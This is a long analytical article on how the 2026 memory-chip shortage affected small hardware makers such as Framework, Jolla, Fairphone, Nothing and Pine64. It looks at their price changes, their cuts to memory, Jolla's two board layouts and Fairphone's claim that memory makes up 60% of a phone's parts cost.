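Patel wrote that Framework had considered several responses and chosen the one that would do the least harm. He did not list the others, but the prices show why Framework could not absorb the cost. It was now paying more for memory than even its new prices, so a 64-gigabyte module cost it more than $1,600. Framework would have lost over $750 on each existing order it filled with one, on a laptop whose base price was $1,199.

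Framework could have charged existing customers the new price and shipped them the laptop they had chosen. Some would probably have preferred that, especially those who needed 64 gigabytes for work. But it would have broken a promise Framework had kept through seven months of price rises, and customers on a fixed budget might have cancelled. As it was, customers who still wanted 64 gigabytes could place a new order at $1,600 and wait for a later batch.

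In July there was little sign that memory was about to get cheaper, so Framework had little reason to delay the laptop further when it was already a month late. Waiting would have tied up more cash in unfinished laptops, and Framework would still have needed to buy the modules eventually.

Cutting the memory let Framework ship with the stock it had. Customers paid $410 less if they went from 64 to 32 gigabytes and $200 less if they went from 32 to 16, and those who objected could cancel for a full refund of their deposit, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices*. Because LPCAMM2 is removable, they could also fit a larger module later, though they would have to pay the price at the time and would be left with the smaller one. Phone customers cannot do this when the memory is soldered in. Patel had told customers that a pre-order guaranteed both the product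 and the price. Framework kept the price of each module but did not deliver the amount of memory these customers had ordered.

MNT, a small German maker of open-source laptops, made a similar choice for a similar reason, halving the SSD capacities it had promised to crowdfunding backers of its Reform Next. Backers had already paid, and MNT had budgeted €50 for each 1-terabyte SSD and €95 for each 2-terabyte one. It had expected small drives to get cheaper as handheld game consoles made them more popular. By the end of March 2026, buying the promised sizes would have put the company at least €33,500 over budget, and MNT (2026) told backers it did not have the money. The lower-capacity drives still cost about €5,000 more than planned, and MNT let backers cancel.

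MNT also redesigned the mainboard to add a slot for full-length SSDs, which are cheaper and easier to find than the short ones it had planned. To make room, it removed a slot for fast memory cards. Backers got less storage than they had paid for but could add a common drive later.

### What other small makers cut

Small Chinese makers of handheld game consoles cut their ranges from March onwards. Retroid raised the price of its 8-gigabyte Pocket 6 by $15, to $244, and discontinued the 12-gigabyte version because it could no longer sell it at a reasonable price. It filled every existing 12-gigabyte order at the original price, according to Time Extension's *The RAMpocalypse Strikes Again As Retroid Reveals Changes To Pocket 6 Pricing* (2026). Framework had been unable to do the same. In June Retroid brought the 12-gigabyte model back with 128 gigabytes of storage instead of 256. Android Authority's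 *The 12GB Retroid Pocket 6 is back, at the cost of storage* reported that it cost $279, the same as the original. Buyers could add the missing storage with a microSD card.

In May, AYN cancelled the remaining orders for its Odin 3 Ultra, which had 24 gigabytes of memory and 1 terabyte of storage. Some customers had already received theirs. The company told the rest that it had asked several suppliers and found no workable alternative. They could take a refund or switch to a model with 16 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of storage at a $20 discount. The discount offset only half of the $40 that AYN had added to the smaller model's price in March, according to Android Authority's *RAM crisis bites again* (2026). Another maker, MagicX, postponed a console priced under $200 until memory became cheaper.

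The shortage also affected expensive devices that contained a lot of memory. AYANEO's Next 2, a Windows handheld with 32 to 128 gigabytes of memory, had a list price of $1,999 to $4,299. The company opened pre-orders in February, but after the Chinese New Year suppliers asked several times as much for storage as before the holiday. In March, AYANEO suspended pre-orders, saying that the console now cost almost twice its selling price to make, and promised to fill existing orders, according to Android Authority's *This $1,999 gaming handheld just got too expensive to make* (2026).

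Even earlier, in January, the Chinese phone maker Meizu confirmed that it had dropped the 22 Air, a slim model meant to compete with Apple's iPhone Air, and blamed memory prices. But Meizu had also reportedly struggled to pay many of its suppliers since April 2025, according to TrendForce, so it would have been in a poor position to buy scarce chips.

The largest cut came in August, when Pine64, which makes inexpensive devices for Linux enthusiasts, stopped producing all of its Linux phones, tablets, e-readers and single-board computers until at least mid-2027. Rudra (2026), in *PINE64 is Halting its Linux Hardware Line*, reported that the company would continue making its smartwatch and soldering iron because they do not rely on the same memory chips. Pine64's Linux devices use eMMC storage, and the chief executive of Phison said the price of an 8-gigabyte eMMC chip had risen from $1.50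 to $20 in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Pine64 halts all Linux hardware manufacturing through at least mid-2027* pointed out that the company sells its hardware close to cost, so it had no profit margin to absorb the increase.

### Nothing's cancelled phone and the trouble with cheap models

Nothing, a London phone maker larger than any of these console firms, sells its cheapest phones under the CMF brand. On 19 June, its co-founder Akis Evangelidis announced that the CMF Phone 2 Pro would have no successor in 2026. The press had been calling the expected successor the CMF Phone 3 Pro. He wrote that at current memory prices "we can't build a phone that feels like a genuine step forward" and sell it at a price that suited CMF, according to TechSpot's *Nothing scraps next CMF phone after memory prices make it too expensive*.

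The CMF Phone 2 Pro started at 18,999 rupees (about $200) in India in April 2025. Evangelidis estimated that the same phone would have cost 30,000 to 35,000 rupees if launched in June 2026, or 58–84% more. A better phone would have cost even more. Nothing's other co-founder, Carl Pei, said that memory now cost more than the processor and the screen combined, according to Android Authority's *Rising RAM prices claims its latest casualty*.

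The design may have survived under the main Nothing brand, though no longer as a cheap phone. Yogesh Brar, a leaker, wrote that existing CMF phone projects had moved to that brand. Nothing did not confirm this, but Evangelidis said that new Nothing phones were coming.

Cheap phones are vulnerable to rising memory prices because a gigabyte costs about the same in any phone. In January a Meizu executive said memory made up over 34% of the cost of mid-range and low-end phones and about 14% for high-end ones, according to TrendForce's *Meizu Reportedly Scraps Meizu 22 Air as Memory Costs Drive Price Hikes* (2026). If memory prices double and nothing else changes, the cheaper phone costs over 34% more to make and the high-end one about 14% more.

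The maker of a cheap phone also has fewer ways to respond. It earns little on each phone, so it can't absorb much of the increase in memory prices. It can't cut the memory far either, because a phone that starts with 6 or 8 gigabytes soon becomes slow with less, whereas a flagship with 16 still works well with 12. If it raises its prices, customers can buy a used phone or keep the one they have. The market-research firm Gartner (2026) expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times faster than buyers of premium ones that year.

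In February, Gartner forecast that new PCs priced under $500 would disappear by 2028. It expected memory to rise from 16% of a PC's bill of materials in 2025 to 23%, which would leave manufacturers unable to absorb the cost on low-margin laptops.

TechRadar's *No, the sub-$500 PC market will not disappear by 2028* disputed Gartner's forecast, arguing that such machines make up about a third of the market and that Gartner has been badly wrong before, for instance in predicting that Windows phones would overtake the iPhone. The size of the market gives manufacturers a reason to keep trying, but it does not make a $499 laptop profitable. Part of the forecast could also come true without anyone dropping a model, because the 17% rise in PC prices that Gartner expected in 2026 would push a $430 laptop past $500.

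Gartner's figures for memory look low. It assumed that the combined price of DRAM and SSDs would rise 130% by the end of 2026. If each PC kept the same amount of memory and storage, that increase would raise their share of the parts cost from 16% to about 30%, so the 23% probably assumes smaller configurations or some older, cheaper stock. TrendForce's forecasts put contract prices above Gartner's year-end level by the second quarter, with conventional DRAM at about three times its price at the end of 2025 and NAND flash at more than two and a half times.

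## December 2025 to October 2026: Jolla's phone with two motherboard layouts

Like the console makers, Jolla reduced the memory in its standard phone, but it also designed two versions of the phone's main circuit board. Each version takes a different form of memory, so Jolla can build phones with whichever form it can buy.

Former Nokia employees founded Jolla in Finland in 2011, according to Kotek's *Jolla Phone*, and the company released its first phone two years later. It develops Sailfish OS, a Linux-based operating system that can also run Android apps. For years most people who wanted Sailfish bought a licence and installed it on a Sony phone. In August 2025 Jolla asked its users what they wanted in a new Jolla phone, and they favoured 12 gigabytes of RAM and 256 gigabytes of storage for under €600.

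Pre-orders opened in December, and Jolla needed about 2,000 to go ahead. It had 5,000 within a week (Jolla, 2025). The total passed 10,000 on 28 February 2026 and had reached about 15,000 when the first phones shipped on 8 July. According to Ojanperä's *Jolla iskee tekoälyn avaamaan rakoon kännykkämarkkinassa*, Jolla hoped to deliver some 20,000 phones in 2026 and 50,000 to 100,000 in 2027, all tiny volumes for a phone maker.

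### The Jolla C2 and buying memory directly

The shortage first affected Jolla through an older, cheaper phone, the C2. The Turkish company Reeder buys the parts, plans production and builds the phone, and Jolla supplies the software. In late 2025 the C2 cost €299 including Finnish VAT. Jolla told customers that "skyrocketing" memory prices were raising its bill of materials and that new orders would cost more from January.

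The last batch of 2025 then sold out. Jolla decided not to order another because memory was expensive and Reeder and its suppliers were taking longer to deliver. In February 2026, Jolla found a few phones left from that batch and sold them for €349, a 17% increase.

When a customer asked why the new phone would fare any better, Jolla answered that it had designed this one itself, chose the components and paid their makers directly. It had also paid in advance for a first batch of memory. Buying directly meant that Jolla, like Framework, now had to find the chips itself, but it also gave Jolla control of the circuit board, which it did not have with the C2.

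### What differs between the boards

One of Jolla's boards takes a combined package of DRAM and NAND flash, and the other takes separate chips. Jolla can switch production between the boards if either type of part runs short, according to 快科技's account of the Reuters report. Jolla calls the combined part a "combo chip" in *Sailfish Community News, September 10, 2026* (2026). The technical details below are general phone engineering and do not come from Jolla.

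Combined packages are common in mid-range phones because they save space. A typical one with LPDDR4X memory and UFS storage measures 11.5 by 13 millimetres, or about 150 square millimetres. A separate UFS chip is often exactly the same size, and a separate LPDDR4X chip adds about 145 square millimetres. The board for separate chips therefore needs nearly twice the area for memory and storage, in a phone where the battery and cameras also need space.

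The board's designers also have to consider the height of the memory. A combined package holds a stack of DRAM and flash chips, which the manufacturer grinds thin to keep the package about a millimetre thick. Separate DRAM and flash packages have shorter stacks and are usually no thicker. Some phones save area by mounting the DRAM on top of the processor, but this makes a taller stack at the hottest spot on the board. Either way, the metal shields and heat-conducting pads above the chips have to fit the new arrangement.

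The wiring is harder to change than the size. DRAM in a mid-range phone typically exchanges data with the processor over 32 parallel lines, plus others for clocks and commands. At LPDDR4X's top speed, each line carries about 4.3 billion bits per second, so one bit lasts less than a quarter of a nanosecond. A signal takes about 0.06 nanoseconds to travel a centimetre along a circuit board, so if one line is a centimetre longer than its neighbours, its bits arrive late by about a quarter of a bit's duration, and the processor may misread them. Engineers therefore keep the DRAM lines short and closely matched in length. UFS storage needs only a few pairs of wires, so a separate storage chip can sit further from the processor.

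When a phone starts, a small program has to set up the DRAM before it can load the operating system. It adjusts the signal timing to suit the chip and wiring, using settings the phone maker has prepared for each approved part. With two boards, Jolla needs settings for both and a way for the program to detect which one it is running on. Sailfish then has the same amount of RAM and storage on either board, and the owner would not notice a difference.

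Engineers also have to test each board for memory errors in heat and cold, check that the phone wakes reliably from sleep, and confirm that the new wiring does not interfere with the antennas. With separate chips, a factory that finds bad DRAM before assembly can discard it and keep the storage, whereas a fault in a combined package wastes both. Jolla separately checks incoming chips to catch used parts.

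### Why one board cannot take either part

Memory chips in phones connect through a grid of solder balls on their underside, and each ball has to land on a pad that carries the right signal. A common package combining LPDDR4X DRAM and storage has 254 balls, while the separate chips have 200 for the DRAM and 153 for the storage, in different patterns. Soldering a DRAM chip onto pads meant for a combined package would connect power, data and ground to the wrong places.

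A board could in principle have all three sets of pads, with some left empty. That would take about 445 square millimetres, three times the area of the combined package alone. It would also split every DRAM line into two branches, one leading to an empty pad. At these speeds, a signal in a dead-end branch reflects back and interferes with the bits that follow. Engineers can tolerate very short dead ends, but two chips side by side would need long ones.

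Laptop makers avoid most of this by using standard connectors. Framework could replace a SanDisk drive with one from ADATA after testing it, without redesigning the mainboard. Jolla can make a similar swap only among parts with the same pattern of solder balls, which usually include larger and smaller versions of the same combined package.

### When a second layout pays for itself

Jolla has to pay for a second layout before it can sell any phones that use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design, prototypes and tests cost €60,000, and that Jolla normally earns €80 per phone towards wages and other fixed costs. If it couldn't get combined packages for a batch of 2,000 phones but could get separate chips for €10 more per phone, the second layout would let it earn €70 per phone, or €140,000 in all. If Jolla would otherwise lose those sales, the layout is worth having when the chance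 of such a shortage is above about 43%.

That is a demanding test for one batch, and two things make it harder. Customers who have waited since the winter might wait another two months, in which case most of the €140,000 would only be delayed. The two forms of memory are also likely to run short together, because both use the same kinds of DRAM and flash. A second board helps when the available chips are in the wrong package, or when one seller has the right DRAM and another has the right flash, but not when nobody has LPDDR to sell.

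A second board is easier to justify at higher volume. The same €60,000 cost comes to €30 per phone over one batch, €3 over the 20,000 phones planned for 2026, and about €1 over next year's target. A company that expects to build several more batches during a long shortage could also need the second board for any of them.

In September 2026 Jolla made 256 gigabytes the phone's minimum storage and began to phase out the 128-gigabyte version. The combined package with 8 gigabytes of RAM and 128 of storage was scarce, and suppliers' forecasts showed no improvement. The package with 256 gigabytes of storage was easier to get in Jolla's quantities. Assuming that the two packages have the same pattern of solder balls, the change needed no new board, which made it cheaper than changing the motherboard layout.

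### Less memory for a higher price

The first three rounds of pre-orders were priced at €499, €549 and €579, all for a phone with 12 GB of RAM and 256 GB of storage, according to Jolla's shop. The price then rose to €649, and the amount of memory included at that price changed twice.

| Delivery round | Standard price | Memory included | Price with 12GB/256GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | €499 | 12GB/256GB | €499 |
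| Batch 2 | €549 | 12GB/256GB | €549 |
| Batch 3 | €579 | 12GB/256GB | €579 |
| September 2026 | €649 | 8GB/256GB | €699 |
| Second September batch | €649 | 8GB/128GB | €749 |
| October 2026 | €649 | 8GB/128GB | €749 |

The standard price rose 30% between the first round and the last, but the price of a phone with the same amount of memory rose 50%, from €499 to €749. Memory costs may not explain the whole increase, since early backers usually get a discount for taking the risk that the phone is never made.

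Jolla kept the price at €649 between the two September batches but halved the storage. In the first September batch, an extra 4 gigabytes of RAM cost €50. In the second, the *Memory and Storage Upgrade* cost €100 and added 128 gigabytes of storage as well as the RAM. If the RAM still accounted for €50 of that, customers were paying another €50 for storage that had been standard one batch earlier. They could instead add storage with a memory card of up to 2 terabytes, but they could not add RAM later.

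Jolla planned to raise the price of the 8GB/256GB version, by then the smallest on offer, from €649 to €679 on 21 September. That would still be €20 less than the same phone with 12GB would have cost in the first September batch.

The type of memory may also have changed. In December 2025 Jolla was aiming for LPDDR5 memory and UFS 3.1 storage, but it warned buyers that the shortage might force a different choice. Wikipedia's *Draft:Jolla Phone* lists the older LPDDR4X and UFS 2.2, and UFS 2.2 has about half the top speed of UFS 3.1. An unfinished Wikipedia article is weak evidence, but if the draft is right, even customers who received all 12 gigabytes got slower memory than Jolla had hoped, and Jolla depended on the type of DRAM that the big manufacturers had been trying to stop making.

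### Batches, deposits and the money tied up in memory

Jolla sold the later phones in limited batches: 1,000 for the first September delivery, 2,000 for the second, and 2,000 for October. Buyers paid a refundable €99 deposit, which locked the price. Jolla said small batches let it plan the memory for each batch and manage its working capital, the cash it needs to buy parts before customers pay for their phones.

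Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the memory for each phone costs €100. A batch of 2,000 phones needs €200,000 of memory, and 2,000 deposits bring in €198,000. Buying for 15,000 phones at once would take €1.5 million. If the market price then fell by 30%, the large stock would lose €450,000 in value and the small one €60,000. If the price rose instead, Jolla would pay more for the next batch of memory, but it could also charge more for those phones.

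Jolla asked customers to pay the rest about two months before delivery, by the end of June for the first September batch and by the end of July for the second. For 2,000 phones at €649, the payments after the deposit come to €1.1 million including tax. Framework's customers had paid only a deposit when it had to find memory for their orders. Jolla's buyers could still cancel and get a refund, but Jolla could then use the phone or chips for the next customer, and both September batches attracted more orders than it had planned for, 1,161 and 2,305.

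The early rounds carried much more risk. Jolla advertised the second batch as a limited run of 2,000, but if the 15,000 orders include both September batches, the first three rounds totaled about 11,500 orders. Jolla began taking those orders in December and bought its first memory, from SK Hynix, at the end of January, when contract prices for phone memory were already climbing steeply. It called the purchase an "initial batch" and did not tell customers how many phones it would cover.

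One customer, who had also backed an earlier Jolla tablet that failed, asked on Jolla's forum how the company would deliver every pre-order at the advertised price. The shop later said that locked prices and limited batches had let it plan its purchases and keep its promise. The deliveries so far support this. Jolla kept the price and the 12 gigabytes of memory for all three rounds, and by 10 September it was halfway through shipping the second. Framework could not do the same for all its customers in July.

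### A price that stopped rising in March

The price of Jolla's combined package peaked at the end of March 2026 and then held until mid-September. Spring forecasts had suggested it would double by autumn.

Those forecasts were in line with the wider market, where TrendForce's forecasts for LPDDR4X in the second and third quarters compound to an increase of 84–98%. The most likely reason Jolla escaped this increase is that it was already paying more than large customers. If it was buying at close to the spot price, contract prices could nearly double over the spring and summer and only catch up with what Jolla already paid. Weak phone sales may also have helped, since the larger brands were cutting production and needed fewer of the same packages.

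Small batches looked better in hindsight because the price stayed flat. A firm that trusted the forecasts in March had good reason to buy everything it would need until Christmas. But at the hypothetical price of €100 per package, buying packages for another 4,000 phones would have tied up €400,000 for months to avoid a price increase that didn't happen.

Jolla wrote in September that price rises were cooling but that supply was still short. It had trouble getting the 8GB/128GB package, the smallest and presumably the cheapest in its range. A steady price was of limited use to a company of this size when the supplier had no packages to sell.

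## August and September 2026: Fairphone's new phone and the 60% figure

Jolla's standard phone for the first September 2026 batch cost €649 and had 8 gigabytes of RAM. On 18 August, Fairphone launched a phone with 12 gigabytes at the same price. Four weeks later its chief executive, Raymond van Eck, told Reuters that memory could make up almost 60% of the parts cost of some cheaper phones, but the figure was misreported in a headline as applying to Fairphone's own phones.

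Fairphone grew out of a campaign about conflict minerals, whose mining can finance armed groups. According to van Eck's *Defying RAMageddon with the new Fairphone* (2026), founder Bas van Abel brought back samples from a cobalt mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the new phone comes in a cobalt blue that recalls the visit. The company now makes phones and headphones designed to last and to be repaired at home. It says fairly sourced or recycled materials make up 51% of the new phone's weight.

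### More memory in the same body

The Fairphone (Gen. 6+) is a revision of the 2025 Gen. 6. According to La Rocco's *Fairphone 6+*, it has 12 gigabytes of RAM instead of 8 and a newer Qualcomm processor, the Snapdragon 7s Gen 4, which runs the same cores as the old one at higher speeds. In Fairphone's laboratory tests, apps opened and switched up to 24% faster. Van Eck calls the memory "DDR5", but phones use low-power versions, so he presumably means LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X.

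Fairphone kept the 6.31-inch screen, the two rear cameras, the battery and the whole modular body. Van Eck argued that phone makers spend millions on slightly thinner frames and altered camera bumps, and that buyers pay for these changes but gain little from them.

Skipping a redesign saves a small company far more per phone than it saves a large one. A new body needs new moulds, new drop and water tests, and a new set of spare parts. As a hypothetical example, if these cost €2 million, a company that sells 100,000 units would have to recover €20 on each, while one that sells 10 million would have to recover 20 cents.

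Keeping the body also simplifies repairs. Fairphone offers a five-year warranty and software updates until 2033, so it has to stock spare parts for years. The same screens and batteries now fit both models. Owners can replace 12 parts with a single screwdriver. La Rocco lists the screen at €89.95, the battery at €39.95 and the charging port at €19.95.

Memory is not one of the 12 parts, so a Gen. 6 owner can't buy the extra 4 gigabytes separately. A Framework customer can reuse a memory module from an old laptop, but Fairphone has to find memory for every phone it sells. The modular design saved Fairphone money on other components but didn't make it less dependent on memory suppliers.

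Adding memory also reduced the number of phones that could be made from each delivery. An allocation of 1.2 million gigabytes is enough for 150,000 phones with 8 gigabytes each, but only 100,000 with 12. A company desperately short of DRAM would be unlikely to choose the larger size unless the larger chips were easier to get. They may have been, since the package Jolla struggled to buy in September was the smallest in its range.

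### What Fairphone charged before and after

Fairphone cut the price of the Gen. 6 during the winter, while most phone makers were preparing to raise theirs. *Fairphone (Gen. 6) now permanently reduced in price* (Oyman, 2026) reports that the Swiss retailer Galaxus announced a permanent reduction on 26 January 2026. A user in the forum thread *Fairphone discounts & deals 2020-2026* found the same €50 cut in Fairphone's own shop and also took it to be permanent.

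| Date | Phone | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 launch | Gen. 6, 8GB | €599 |
| January 2026 | Gen. 6, 8GB | €549 |
| 18 August 2026 | Gen. 6+, 12GB | €649 |

On 16 September WinFuture reported that Fairphone, unlike Framework, had not yet raised its prices. This is true if it means that neither model cost more than it had at launch. But Fairphone's newest phone cost 8% more than the Gen. 6 had at launch, and 18% more than the Gen. 6 after its price cut. If the Gen. 6 had also gone back to €599 by September, it cost 9% more than in February. Brecher's *Fairphone 6+ wird wegen DRAM-Krise deutlich teurer* reports that Fairphone raised the list prices of both models in December.

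Buyers of the Gen. 6+ got more RAM and a faster processor for the extra €50, of which Fairphone keeps about €41 after Dutch sales tax. Jolla charged €50 in September for 4 gigabytes of RAM alone. If that charge is a rough guide to what the memory cost a small maker, the price difference covered the added RAM but left little or nothing for the faster processor or for the higher cost of the first 8 gigabytes and the storage. Fairphone must have saved money elsewhere, earned less on each phone or paid less for its memory than Jolla did.

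### What van Eck told Reuters

Van Eck said that memory can make up almost 60% of the bill of materials in phones that cost around $400. Tom's Hardware reported this in the body of its article, but its headline, "Fairphone says memory now 60% of materials cost", left out "can", "almost" and the price of the phones. A reader would naturally take the headline's 60% as a figure from Fairphone's accounts. WinFuture kept the qualifications, giving the share as up to 60% in phones at the lower end of the mid-range.

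Fairphone doesn't sell a phone in that class. TechSpot's *Fairphone brings its $649 repairable Gen 6+ smartphone to the US* (2026) lists the Gen. 6+ at $649.99 in the United States. Van Eck was therefore giving an estimate for other companies' phones. He buys many of the same kinds of parts, so he is well placed to make one, but neither outlet reports a calculation, how much memory such a phone has, or whether he was counting storage as well as RAM.

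The 60% figure is also easy to confuse with a share of the retail price. If the parts of a $400 phone cost $250 and memory makes up 60% of that, the memory costs $150, or 37.5% of what the customer pays.

### How far memory prices would have to rise

Suppose memory makes up a share *s* of the parts cost before the shortage, so that the other parts make up 1 − *s*. If the price of memory rises to *k* times its old level and nothing else changes, memory now costs *ks* and the whole phone costs *ks* + 1 − *s*. The new share is

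*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

If this is 60%, then *k* = 1.5 × (1 − *s*) / *s*, so a lower starting share requires a larger price rise.

| Memory's share at the start | Price rise needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 times |
| 15% | 8.5 times |
| 20% | 6 times |
| 25% | 4.5 times |
| 34% | 2.9 times |

By the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce's contract prices for conventional DRAM were 4.9 to 5.6 times their level of a year earlier. Phone memory probably rose by a similar amount. LPDDR5X rose to 3.7 to 3.9 times its price at the end of 2025, and if it also rose with the rest of the market in the last quarter of that year, it reached 5.3 to 5.9 times its price of a year earlier. NAND flash rose much less, to about 3.0 to 3.5 times its level of a year earlier.

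Storage prices rose less than RAM prices, so a phone's total memory bill rose less than fivefold. If RAM was 60% of that bill before the shortage and storage was 40%, and their prices rose to 5.5 and 3.3 times their earlier levels, the combined bill would have risen to about 4.6 times its earlier level. Memory's share of a phone's parts cost would then have risen from 15% to 45%, from 20% to 54%, or from 25% to 61%, depending on where it started.

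On these assumptions, van Eck's figure holds only for a phone in which memory already made up about a quarter of the parts cost, and only if he counted storage as memory. RAM alone would now make up 43% of that phone's parts cost, because the rising price of storage adds to the rest of the bill.

Most published estimates of memory's share before the shortage are below a quarter. IDC put memory at 15–20% for a mid-range phone in December 2025, and IT Brief UK gives 10–15% as the historical share for smartphones. A Meizu executive's figures from January 2026, which TrendForce relayed, were higher for cheap phones.

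| Source | Date | Phones | Memory's share of parts cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT Brief UK | before the shortage | all | 10–15% |
| IDC | December 2025 | mid-range | 15–20% |
| Meizu executive | January 2026 | mid-range and low-end | over 34% |
| Meizu executive | January 2026 | high-end | about 14% |
| IT Brief UK | 2026 | some phones | 30–40% |
| Van Eck | September 2026 | around $400 | almost 60% |

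These figures cover memory as a whole and don't separate RAM from storage. IT Brief UK also cites an estimate by the market-research firm Counterpoint that rising DRAM prices alone had already added about 25% to the parts cost of low-end phones. The two sets of figures are roughly consistent. If the parts of a cheap phone cost $100, including $15 of memory, and DRAM then adds $25, memory makes up $40 of $125, or 32%.

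The Meizu figure is the most useful check because it covers cheaper phones and needs fewer quarters of price rises added to it. The executive's 34% would have risen to about 64% by September if it reflected prices at the end of 2025, or to about 50% if it already included the steep rise of early 2026. Van Eck's "almost 60%" falls between the two. IDC's 15–20% leads to 45–54%, so Van Eck's estimate looks high for a typical mid-range phone but believable for a cheap one with a lot of memory.

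A small company that buys closer to the spot price might also see higher figures than these. Prices elsewhere in the market rose at very different rates. A 32-gigabyte kit for desktop PCs went from about $70 in July 2025 to $324 early the next year, according to Fast Company Middle East. That 4.6-fold increase came before the big contract increases of spring 2026. Rojas (2026) reported in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the price of a common laptop chip had more than doubled in a year. Neither product is phone memory, so these figures can't confirm van Eck's, but they show how much the increase depends on the chip and the buyer.

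### The same memory in cheaper and dearer phones

The same amount of memory makes up a larger share of a phone's cost when the other parts are cheaper. The three phones compared here each contain $150 of memory, but their other parts cost different amounts. That memory would have cost about $33 before the shortage if prices rose 4.6 times.

| Other parts | Parts cost before | Parts cost after | Increase | Memory's share after |
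|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $133 | $250 | 88% | 60% |
| $200 | $233 | $350 | 50% | 43% |
| $400 | $433 | $550 | 27% | 27% |

All three makers pay $117 more per phone, but only the maker of the cheapest one has seen its parts cost nearly double.

The first row also suggests that van Eck was thinking of phones that used to be cheaper, since a phone with $133 of parts would have sold for far less than $400 before the shortage. The phone maker Nothing, for example, estimated that a CMF phone that cost about $200 in 2025 would have cost roughly $315–370 in June 2026. Some of the phones that cost around $400 in September 2026 were therefore $200 phones with very expensive memory. Memory would make up a smaller share in a phone that already cost $400 in 2025 and had a better screen and camera.

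The cheapest phones can end up costing more to make than they sell for. Suppose a phone that sells for $100 has $60 of parts, of which $15 is memory. If the price of memory rises to 4.6 times its original level, the memory costs $69 and the parts total $114. The maker would have to cut the memory or charge more, which is why IT Brief UK warns that phones under $100 may permanently stop being worth making. By July the higher costs were already weakening sales of mass-market phones and widening the gap between premium brands and makers that rely on cheap phones, according to *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026).

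Memory and storage probably make up well below 60% of the Gen. 6+'s parts bill. If 8 gigabytes of RAM and the storage cost $150, 12 gigabytes with the same storage would cost about $205 on the assumptions above. That would be 60% of the bill only if everything else in the phone cost $137. The 12 spare parts sell for €412 in total, excluding the processor and the main circuit board. Spare-part prices include tax, warehousing and profit, so they overstate what Fairphone pays, but $137 still looks too low for the rest of a $650 phone. If the other parts cost $250, memory and storage would make up 45% of the bill.

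### Did fair treatment secure the chips?

The 60% figure helps explain why Fairphone could keep selling phones when makers of cheaper ones stopped, but not how it got the memory. Executives at three small device makers told Reuters that availability was a bigger constraint than price, according to Cyprus Mail's *Smaller phone and laptop makers dig in for years of memory scarcity* (2026).

Van Eck credits Fairphone's relationships with its component suppliers and manufacturing partners. He wrote that the company had built these over many years and did not try to squeeze its partners' margins. He also believes that large suppliers like to show their parts in a repairable phone made under decent working conditions, and that this kept Fairphone "a vital seat at the table" when supplies ran short.

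There is good evidence that memory makers care about how a customer behaves. The semiconductor analyst Jim Handy told Tuddenham that companies with a history of cancelling orders, paying late or being hard to work with go to the back of the queue. This makes sense because a supplier that can sell everything it makes can choose the small customers that cause less trouble. It will also need customers who keep buying in the next slump. A company that had ordered steadily through the weak market of 2024 would have had a record of reliability in 2026 that a newcomer with more cash lacked.

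Fairphone's small size could have helped it get memory. At 12 gigabytes each, 100,000 phones need 1.2 million gigabytes, about as much as 70 of Nvidia's GB300 server racks. A supplier that wanted to keep Fairphone as a customer could do so without letting down more important customers. But it could drop Fairphone just as easily, so being small only helps a company that the supplier already has some reason to favour.

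Handy's remarks support only part of van Eck's argument. Any company can pay on time and stick to its orders without having a social mission. Fairphone's best-documented fair treatment is of workers. It reports paying $1.25 million in living-wage bonuses since 2019, and Lempers's *A fair tech industry isn't impossible. It costs a dollar per phone* urges other companies to do the same. Such payments may well make factories and their staff more loyal, but there is less reason to think they would persuade a memory maker to turn down a larger order, and van Eck named no memory supplier that had done so.

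His explanation also fits poorly with what happened at other companies. Framework had good relationships with several suppliers and still had too few large modules in July. Jolla bought its first memory for the new phone only in January 2026, yet the phones it had shipped to early buyers by September had the promised 12 gigabytes. Few companies have longer or closer supplier relationships than Apple, yet memory makers were pushing for higher prices from it too and moving capacity elsewhere, according to *Memory suppliers push prices higher as Apple and automakers face tighter supply* (Huang, 2026).

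Size and firm commitments seem to have mattered more across the market. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on an earnings call that larger device makers could get more memory while smaller ones were scrambling and "cannot complete the products", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Tuddenham reported that the big cloud companies had already signed supply agreements running through 2028. *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) reports that other manufacturers were also locking in long-term contracts by July 2026. If Fairphone had such a contract, it would explain both the supply and the steady price. Van Eck mentions "steady commercial contracts" but gives no terms.

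Fairphone may also have got memory through a manufacturing partner. Light, for example, orders its chips through Foxconn, which builds its phones. A manufacturer that buys for several brands has more bargaining power with suppliers than any one of its small customers. If so, the manufacturer's relationship with the memory maker was the one that mattered. This would fit Van Eck's account, which includes manufacturing partners, but it has less to do with fairness.

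Another possibility is that Fairphone bought its memory early. It cut the price of the Gen. 6 in January, in a quarter when phone memory prices rose by about 90%. That would have been reckless if it had to buy at the new price, but makes much more sense if the phones or their chips were already paid for. Fairphone may have just wanted to clear slow-selling phones, but that would also mean it had stock. LPDDR5X cost about a quarter as much at the end of 2025 as it did when the Gen. 6+ went on sale, so even a partial supply bought at the earlier price would have made it much easier to offer the phone for €649. Fairphone would have needed to settle on 12 gigabytes by the end of 2025, or to have bought chips it could use in either model.

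If Fairphone's old stock had run out by December, that would explain the price rise that month. Van Eck credited good relationships with securing chips and never claimed that they kept the chips cheap, so the rise doesn't prove him wrong.

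## September to November 2026: testing for refurbished and counterfeit memory chips

A device maker that buys memory from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor can trace the chips to the factory. A firm without an allocation often has to use independent brokers or online marketplaces, whose chips may have had several owners. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Jolla was stress-testing samples from every incoming batch of memory to find refurbished chips sold as new. By late November the American computer maker Purism was buying memory in lots as small as five chips, some of it on eBay.

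Much of the memory brokers sell is new, such as surplus stock from phone makers that have cut production. But when the shortage makes quotes expire daily, a buyer can't spend a week testing samples before paying, and a seller with other customers waiting has little reason to accept returns.

### Why used chips became worth recovering

To recover a memory chip, a workshop heats an old circuit board until the solder melts, then lifts the chip off, cleans it and tests it. It then adds new solder balls to the underside, a step called reballing, so that the chip can be attached to another board. Reballing is an established repair technique. EconoTimes' *Reballed Memory May Reach 9% of Smartphone Market in 2027* (2026) cites a technical paper from the University of Maryland and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that lists salvaging parts from defective or discarded boards among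 the uses of reballing.

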